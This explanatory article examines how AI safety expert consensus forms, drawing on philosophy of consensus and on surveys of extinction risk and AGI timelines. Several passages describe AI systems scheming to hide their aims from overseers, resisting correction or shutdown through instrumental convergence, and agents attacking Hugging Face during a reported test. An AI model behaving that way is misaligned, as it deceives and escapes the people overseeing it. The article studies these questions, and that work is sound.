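# How expert consensus in AI safety responds to criticism and evidence

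## What is expert consensus in AI safety, and what counts as a challenge to it?

AI safety is a research field that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially from future systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Most of its researchers agree on some questions about how large the danger is, which technical methods might reduce it and what work should come first. Most ministers, journalists and voters cannot check the reasoning behind this consensus, so they rely on the consensus itself. That is sensible only if the researchers would change their views when their reasons turned out to be wrong.

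### How the field grew

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines might one day take control from people. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the news site Transformer, traces the modern field to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and whose writings drew many of today's researchers into the subject. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the field's best-known illustration, the paperclip maximiser, a machine that pursues the trivial goal of making paperclips so effectively that it uses up everything people need.

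*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the argument for worrying about advanced AI. As AI systems become more capable, they will take longer sequences of actions towards their goals without supervision. Those goals may differ from what the designers intended, because trainers sometimes reward the wrong thing and because a system can learn a goal that fits its training examples but goes wrong elsewhere. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A capable enough system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction. Researchers fear that this could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's estimate of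 the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

Most academics long regarded all this as fringe. Around 2016 it began to enter machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, founded a centre for it at Berkeley, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out research problems about unintended and harmful behaviour in real systems. Meanwhile, first DeepMind and then OpenAI had begun to hire safety researchers, and could offer them more computing power than a university could. According to Transformer, these companies restricted what their staff could publish from about 2022, as they turned to commercial products. OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year. In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction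 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England and asked for a regular scientific assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

Much of the technical work concerns alignment, making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the method is useful because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. It is difficult to apply to systems whose work no person can judge.

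Another worry is scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers in order to pursue them later. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) cites several experiments in which models schemed after testers gave them a bad goal, but only preliminary evidence that models scheme without being given one. A scheming model would behave well while being watched, so many researchers want evidence beyond behaviour. Some work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Mechanistic interpretability looks for a full causal account. Others read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this helps only to the extent that the written steps match the process that produced the answer.

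### Who counts as an expert

The phrase "AI experts" covers at least four groups. AI safety researchers work primarily on reducing harm from AI, mostly from advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers publish on machine learning, whether or not they work on safety. AI ethics researchers study social harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Superforecasters have a measured record of forecasting world events very accurately, and don't need special knowledge of AI.

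The apparent consensus depends on which experts are asked. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements. On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The gap is wide, but the sample is very limited. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The safety researchers' reported averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

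There are reasons to trust and to doubt each group. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems are built, and they did not choose their careers out of fear of AI. Yet 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though it is a central step in the argument they were judging. Safety researchers have studied the argument, but they seldom take up the work unless they already think the danger is serious, so their agreement partly reflects who joined. Field found that the people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned, and he concludes that safety researchers should explain their ideas better. But the same correlation would appear if people who found the argument implausible had stopped reading about it.

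The dispute with AI ethics researchers is over what the field includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should cover every project that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They show that, in practice, many researchers and organisations define the field by catastrophic risk. The choice of definition affects who sits on panels and advises governments as an expert. It also affects what the experts seem to think, because putting catastrophe first is close to a condition of membership under the narrow definition but one group's position under the broad one.

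### What people agree on, and how agreement shows

Experts can agree on the size of the risk, the methods that might reduce it, or the priorities for research and policy, and those who agree on one can differ on the others. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. At least roughly a fifth of respondents must therefore have accepted both statements, which are compatible because a danger can deserve attention and still be smaller than some people claim. It is therefore a misreading to cite the 77% as agreement that the danger is large.

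Agreement also takes different forms. One is a set of similar private estimates, like those a survey collects. The philosopher Steve Fuller calls this kind of agreement accidental, because each person reaches the view alone, for their own reasons, and may understand the question differently. For example, two people could forecast the same date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and expect very different machines, because definitions vary. AGI generally means a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. On a Google DeepMind scale, a system is "competent AGI" when it equals the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Field asked about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

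Signed statements are a second form of consensus. Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, treats a scientific consensus as joint acceptance, in which members adopt a claim as the group's position and reason from it, though some may not believe it. Signatories of the 2023 statement could agree on its one sentence even if their estimates of the risk differed greatly. Bengio and colleagues warn that their text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser. Groups sometimes use a shared text to hide disagreement. Miller cites the historian John Beatty on a 1956 report in which leading American geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe radiation doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

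The remaining form of consensus is shared practice, meaning what researchers work on, teach and fund. It is the easiest form to observe, but belief is only one of its causes. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in 2024 that academics had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza.

### Challenges and responses

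A challenge to a view is anything that, if sound, would give the people who hold it reason to change their minds. It may be an argument against one of their premises, an experimental result, a failed forecast or an event, but it has to bear on something the view depends on. Researchers call a question a "crux" if its answer would change a person's mind about a larger dispute. It is not a mistake to ignore a refutation that doesn't bear on a crux.

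People can disagree about whether a result is relevant at all, and in AI safety the different meanings of "alignment" add to the disagreement. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three uses of the word. Some researchers mean that a system reliably does the task its user sets. Others mean that a system in use does not create or worsen harmful social trends. A third group means that a powerful future system will not pursue its own ends against human interests and escape human control. If a new training method makes chatbots invent fewer facts, researchers who care about reliability will call it progress in alignment. Researchers who fear an AI takeover may object to it, because it makes systems more competent without improving the systems' aims.

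So a critic who cites well-behaved chatbots as evidence against catastrophe may be answering a claim that nobody in the takeover camp made. But this defence has limits because, as Jha and colleagues note, the camp's members run experiments on present systems as stand-ins for future ones. If they count alarming results from these experiments as evidence, they have to count reassuring ones too.

People can respond in several ways to a challenge that does bear on their view. One such challenge is the objection that people could simply switch off an AI system that misbehaved.

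- Concession: they accept the point and lower their estimate of the risk.
- Repair of the argument: they grant that people can switch off today's systems, and limit the claim to systems able to hide their aims until it is too late.
- Rebuttal: they argue that a system with almost any goal has reason to prevent a shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off.
- Quiet change of practice: they drop the argument from their talks, start work on reliable off-switches and never mention the critic.
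- No reply: they carry on as before.

Concession and rebuttal are easy to recognise. Repair is harder to judge, because a repaired argument may be better or only harder to test. It helps to ask whether the new version could still turn out false. A change of practice doesn't show what caused it. For example, Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and that Google DeepMind announced a partial retreat from such work. Criticism may have prompted the retreat, but the company's own results could as easily have done so.

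A community's silence in response to criticism is also ambiguous. The philosopher Helen Longino sets four norms for a community whose agreement counts as knowledge: public venues for criticism, uptake of that criticism, publicly recognised standards, and an equal hearing for everyone with the relevant competence. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports Alvin Goldman's objection that, on a strict reading, evolutionary biologists break the uptake norm whenever they decline to debate creationists. A missing reply therefore counts against a community only if the criticism deserved one, and someone has to judge that from the merits of the criticism.

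### When agreement is itself evidence

An outsider who cannot judge the merits needs some other way to tell whether a consensus deserves trust. Miller proposed one in 2013 and returned to the problem in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024). He counts a view as the consensus even if a few scientists reject it. Some deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, but nearly everyone builds research and treatment on the view that it does. He then asks what best explains the agreement. It could be knowledge; luck, as when someone reads the right time off a broken watch; a shared bias or misleading evidence; or a decision to agree for the sake of some other aim, as with the geneticists. Knowledge is the best explanation, he argues, when the consensus meets three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree.

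Consensus requires experts to mean the same thing by their main terms and accept the same tests of a claim. Otherwise, their agreement is only verbal. They can still interpret a theory differently. Physicists, for example, all use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it implies about reality. In such cases, the consensus covers only what they share.

The second requirement is varied lines of evidence. A conclusion that several independent methods support is less likely to be a by-product of any one of them, just as a pattern that appears under several types of microscope probably belongs to the sample and not to one instrument. Miller asks only that the evidence appear to converge and that the group not ignore or suppress contrary evidence, because scientists have no agreed formula for weighing different kinds of evidence.

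He also requires social diversity among the people who agree. Epidemiology and chemistry might both support a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. If we then learned that tobacco companies had helped pay for every study, the evidence would look as varied as before, but knowledge would no longer be the best explanation for the agreement. Having participants with different employers, funders, backgrounds and habits guards against influences that an outsider can identify and, to some extent, against ones nobody has noticed.

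Aviezer Tucker, another philosopher, thinks that less will do. In his view an uncoerced consensus in a large group is good evidence if its members share no interest or bias that could explain it. Different biases, he argues, would hardly all lead to one conclusion. Write C for the consensus, K for shared knowledge and B₁ to Bₙ for the biases of different subgroups. For bias to be the better explanation, Tucker says, we would need

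P(C | B₁) × P(C | B₂) × … × P(C | Bₙ) > P(C | K),

and a product of many fractions is very small. Miller replies that the left-hand side gives the chance of complete agreement, which is tiny in any large group. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all of them will accept it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will do so about 97% of the time. Separate influences have also pushed scientists towards the same error. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An eminent author had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from lasting treatment than from a single course of antibiotics. Barry Marshall had to infect and cure himself to help overturn the consensus.

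Jacob Stegenga objects to the diversity condition because he thinks a community can be judged by its procedures alone. He would check whether they take in all the available evidence, assess it on several criteria, and limit how freely people may interpret it. He grants that diversity tends to go with the first two, but argues that stricter methods can limit interpretation without diversity, and that too much diversity makes interpretation harder to limit. Judging the procedures may be enough for a specialist who can inspect them. Outsiders usually can't, but they can often find out who took part and who funded the work.

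## What do experts estimate, and how have their estimates moved?

AI safety researchers who answer surveys typically put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI between 10% and 30%. The typical answer among machine-learning researchers was 5% until 2023 and 10% in a survey from December 2024. Their forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 to 2042 in the eight years up to that survey. But each survey went to a different set of people, so the averages could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

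### Surveys of AI safety researchers

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied the long-term risks of AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and research centres in Oxford and Berkeley. About 38% (44 people) replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for a loss caused by too little technical safety research. For a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean 40%. These estimates include futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have achieved, so they are not estimates of extinction.

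The result depended heavily on who replied. Five of the 27 respondents who named their employer worked at MIRI. Those five gave an average answer of 80% to the question about unintended behaviour, while respondents from the other named employers averaged 28%. Bensinger also suspected that some people gave higher answers because they knew where he worked, or because they had followed the online discussion that prompted the survey.

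In August 2020, another group of researchers sent a survey to 135 people at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). They published the results in 2021. Their question covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, which includes wars and deliberate misuse as well as systems that behave in unintended ways. The estimates were lower than Bensinger's, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, although one would expect the broader question to produce higher ones.

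The mix of employers accounts for part of the gap. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI. Reweighting Bensinger's sample to have the same share of MIRI staff lowers the mean among respondents with a named employer from 37% to about 29%. The answer format may account for some of the rest. Bensinger let people enter any number, while the 2020 respondents chose from a list that began with the lowest values and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. A long run of small numbers can make a small answer look normal. One participant later described feeling uneasy about choosing 65% when they expected reputable colleagues to say 10%.

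The 2020 survey's main purpose was to find out which kinds of catastrophe researchers had in mind. Its organisers asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

- a single hostile system quickly takes over the world;
- many systems that learned to seek influence during training fail catastrophically once they are capable enough;
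- people gradually lose influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about;
- AI makes a war between humans worse;
- someone misuses AI on purpose.

The median probabilities for the five scenarios were almost equal, between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two of the scenarios 10% or less. Respondents rated their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Two people who both put the overall risk at 10% could therefore be worried about quite different events. Their agreement would not meet Miller's requirements for a consensus, because they would not mean the same thing by the risk.

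In the most recent survey of this kind, in February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. Because the question combined two outcomes, it would be wrong to cite 25% as the leaders' estimate of human extinction. Some respondents separated the two, including one who put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment a significant possibility.

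The selection of respondents matters here too. The organisers would have had little reason to invite anyone who thinks the risk negligible. Selection also affects timelines, because someone who expects AGI in a century has less reason to work on its dangers now. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Critics of the survey complained that the organisers had drawn mainly on one circle of organisations, which one critic reckoned to represent about 30% of thinking in the field. They counted MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers as separate circles. Anyone estimating the median for the whole field would have to correct for underrepresented pessimists as well as optimists.

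In chronological order, the three surveys give medians of 10%, 30% and 25%. These figures don't establish a trend, because the surveys asked different people about different outcomes and periods. The 2020 survey also asked about the next 50 years, which is closer to the summit's question, and the median for that was 5%. Some of the difference between 5% in 2020 and 25% in 2026 may be a real rise in concern, but nobody has put the same question to comparable samples.

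### Machine-learning researchers since 2016

Katja Grace leads a series of surveys at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Their main strength is that they repeat questions, with most of the wording unchanged. Each round contacts researchers who have recently published at leading venues. AI Impacts describes the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its previous survey had 2,778 respondents.

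The main timeline question is when high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimate the year by which its probability will reach a given level, and others estimate the probability that it will exist by a given year. AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a curve and combines the curves into a single forecast, on the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

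| Survey fielded | Respondents | Median risk | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

The 2016 risk figure is the median probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The figures from 2022 onward come from a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the "extremely bad" question was also 5% in 2022 and 2023.

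In these results, timelines shortened by years up to 2023 while the median estimate of risk stayed at 5%. In the December 2024 answers, shown in the last row, the median doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. AI Impacts did not publish those answers until September 2026, so 5% was still the latest available figure for most of the intervening period.

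The median's rise from 5% to 10% exaggerates how far opinion moved. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can double when only a few of them change their answers. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two or three in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

In 2023, the median already depended on how the question was worded. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version had a median of 5%, as did a version limited to the next 100 years. The version that specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause had a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one route to such a catastrophe, so a catastrophe by that route cannot be more probable than one from any cause. The 2023 respondents were divided between 5% and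 10%, and by the end of 2024 slightly more respondents, whether the same people or new ones, were on the higher side.

The movement in timelines is larger and harder to dismiss. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date moved only two years earlier. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that the wait had become about eight years shorter, but six of those years had passed between the two surveys. The biggest jump came in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six venues instead of two that year, so some of the jump could come from the new participants. Invitations for the December 2024 survey went to authors from the same six venues, and the date moved another five years earlier.

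Yet a small difference in wording changes the estimates far more than a year of AI progress does. AI Impacts also asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every job. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey put the 50% date at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In December 2024 the two dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain why. The 2042 date is therefore weak evidence about when the technology will arrive. The change since 2016 is better evidence about opinion, because the wording stayed the same and the date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2098.

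Individual estimates also vary widely around the averages. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski recommends combining the task and occupation questions and plotting the range of individual answers. On his plot of the 2023 data, the middle half of respondents put the 50% date between about 2045 and some time after 2120. The equivalent range among the summit attendees was 2031 to 2036. The attendees used a less demanding definition of AGI and answered two years later, but a group that invites people with similar concerns will also tend to agree more than researchers at large.

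A quarter of the December 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Richard Hanania takes this spread to mean that the field has no consensus for an outsider to trust. He is right that there is no consensus on the probability, but people who disagree about a probability can still agree on what follows from it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 17% could both want it a thousand times lower. Most respondents share the view that the danger is too large to ignore, though a quarter of respondents come close to rejecting even that view.

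### Objections to the surveys, and the replies

AI Impacts' results have drawn objections since at least the 2023 round. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the wording of the extinction question and the project's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object more fundamentally to asking researchers for a probability of extinction. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, conceals how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks might be.

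Grace answers most of these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any funder. Much of the money raised for the surveys goes to respondents, who get $50 each, to persuade people with no interest in the topic to take part. That is a good answer to the suspicion that the organisers steer the results, but it does not address the subtler effect of an organisation's interests on what it asks about. A project founded on other concerns might have run four surveys on AI and unemployment, and newspapers would then have quoted median estimates of job losses.

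Fifteen per cent of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who were not worried about AI had probably ignored the invitation. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and no risks. Of those who answered anything, 95% got to the end, so few unconcerned people can have left when they reached the questions about extinction. Even if those who left and the few who skipped the question had all been less concerned than everyone who answered it, the median would still have been 5%.

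Her most useful check uses an AI Impacts question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs, so committed safety researchers were at most a small minority. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median risk was again 5%.

This makes it unlikely that the headline figure comes from worried researchers answering in large numbers. But if people who have barely thought about the question give the same median answer as everyone else, many of them may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" rather than as a considered estimate. Grace does report somewhat higher estimates from those who had thought about it a lot, which agrees with Field's finding that familiarity and concern are correlated.

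Some critics also suspect that people who answer 5% mean a much smaller number, because few people are used to thinking about tiny probabilities. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group of respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that someone who meant a minute chance would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that the many respondents who gave 10% or 50% can hardly have meant a tiny fraction. She seems right that the median is not just a mistake in expressing a tiny probability. But an effect that large is still a reason not to treat the numbers as measurements, though she notes that researchers had observed it only once.

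Grace largely accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but she defends asking for probabilities for two reasons. First, the surveys have disproved the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Second, governments deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology rely on some guess about the future anyway, so they may as well know what well-informed people guess. Both arguments hold even if the 5% figure is inaccurate, so neither justifies quoting it as a measure of the danger. She also concedes that the question combines extinction with disempowerment, and that respondents may put only a small part of their probability on extinction itself.

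O'Donovan and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by letting researchers name their own concerns. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers with recent preprints in four areas of AI, without offering payment, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment or control. More mentioned malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). In a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or are in balance with them.

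The two sides have also argued about whose sample is better. Grace puts the response rate of this survey at 4%, against 15% for hers, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. About 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis. Grace's 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, and 14% reached the last question. The fair comparison is therefore 7.6% with 15%, or 5.3% with 14%. AI Impacts still had the higher rate, but its lead largely disappeared in December 2024, when its rate fell to 10%.

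O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". The open question is too narrow to support this, because it asked for a single greatest worry. A person can find a 10% chance of catastrophe plausible and still worry more about the fake videos that already exist. AI Impacts found the same order of concerns when it gave respondents a list of scenarios for the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

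The results of the two surveys conflict much less than the views of the people who ran them. Few machine-learning researchers bring up existential risk unprompted, but about half assign it a probability of 10% or more when asked. Answers to the open question are the better evidence of what researchers think about, and they refute the claim that most AI researchers regard extinction as the main issue. They are weak evidence of how probable researchers think extinction is.

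### Changed minds and changed samples

None of these surveys followed individuals over time, although the 2020 survey of safety researchers asked them how their views had changed. Of those who answered, 69% said that since their first year in the field, they had lowered their estimate of the chance that a single hostile system would quickly take over. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made this the best-known scenario, so most of these researchers believed that they had moved away from the field's original picture. They may have lowered their estimates only because they came to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. People also remember their old opinions poorly, so it is better to record a forecast when someone makes it and ask the same person again later.

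The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the summer of 2025 the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

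Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the average expert forecast on a scale of AI's impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89, and ended up close to where the experts had started. The same people gave both forecasts, so the rise reflects a real but small change of mind. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level, so large revisions almost cancelled out. A higher score means a larger impact, whether good or bad, so it doesn't imply a higher P(doom).

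The panel's forecast for AGI is much later than the summit's. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Strictly, these are predictions about the panel's future opinion rather than about AGI itself. The institute had blurred that distinction in the report behind *Introducing LEAP* and corrected it after a critic objected. The institute first asked this question in spring 2026, so the answers cannot show whether the panel's AGI timeline has moved.

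The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. The institute also asked how long a software task, in hours of skilled human work, AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks this measure, and the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the panel had expected by the end of the year had happened with more than seven months left. The forecasts could still prove accurate, and they are weak evidence about 2050 either way.

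Individual researchers have made more striking statements, especially since OpenAI found that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, estimated in April 2023 that the chance of an AI takeover was 22%. In September 2026 he said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He appears to have revised how soon a disaster could happen, which he could have done without changing his 22% estimate.

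Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in the same week that the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade was above 10%. The summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed this estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general and changed the period to "this decade", which would make the forecast considerably more alarming. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in these interviews Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at roughly half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts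 and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Without earlier estimates from the same people for the same outcome, we can't tell from the interviews whether their views changed over the summer.

These statements also come from people whom the surveys mostly miss. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the December 2024 survey expected staff at the leading AI companies to be under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deliberately recruited specialists in AI risk, but only nine of its 272 experts said that they worked for a frontier AI company. Newspaper readers saw a median of 5% in 2024 and estimates of 10% to 50% in September 2026. Most of that difference could come from hearing university researchers first and company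 safety staff afterwards, rather than from a shift in expert opinion.

A poll from early October 2026 gives a first impression of wider opinion after the Hugging Face attack. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The sample is small, and Cybernews has no earlier poll to compare it with. AI Impacts has repeated its survey over time, but its latest responses date from nineteen months before the attack.

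## How do researchers come to hold their views?

AI safety researchers often come across the case for catastrophic risk from AI in a book or on an internet forum, learn to do research from people who already accept it, and then take jobs or grants from organisations that exist because of it. People enter most fields in a similar way, and this doesn't make their conclusions wrong. But it does make their agreement weaker evidence for an outsider, who still has only one argument to assess if a hundred people rely on the same one.

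### The field as a culture

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues examined how AI safety researchers form their views in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and values by which a community produces claims and decides which to believe. The study describes the community in detail, based on an analysis of its forums, forecasts, research papers and contests. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she began the work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into a community she had known at Berkeley as small and tightly clustered.

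The study describes four activities that hold the community together and spread its ideas:

- Online forums and career advice bring people in. A computing student who worries about the ethics of her subject might join a student group, read *Superintelligence*, follow the forums and choose a job making an AI company's models safer.
- Forecasting turns expectations about AGI into dates and probabilities that other people can cite.
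- Research papers turn a general worry into technical problems that a newcomer can work on.
- Prize competitions pay people, including outsiders, to take up the community's questions.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. For instance, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon makes a career in safety look urgent, and the people who choose that career go on to write papers and forecasts of their own. The prizes fit this picture only partly, because one of them offered money for disagreement. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of AI risk in either direction, though the fund collapsed before it could pay.

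People in the field said little about the study in public. A reader on one of the forums the study describes complained that the introduction lists what the researchers did without making the main finding clear. The complaint has some merit. An account of how people acquire a belief can show whether their agreement is good evidence, but not whether the belief is true.

A more serious weakness is that Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, even though most academic fields also have mentors, prizes and favourite meeting places. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) does compare AI safety with AI ethics, using co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Of the collaborations that involved a safety specialist, 73.5% were with another safety specialist. This is far more than random mixing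 would produce, since safety specialists made up 27% of the authors in the network. But the figure for ethics specialists was 68.2%, which suggests that AI safety is only slightly more closed than AI ethics. The comparison is rough, because Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by keywords and left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the AI safety field publishes.

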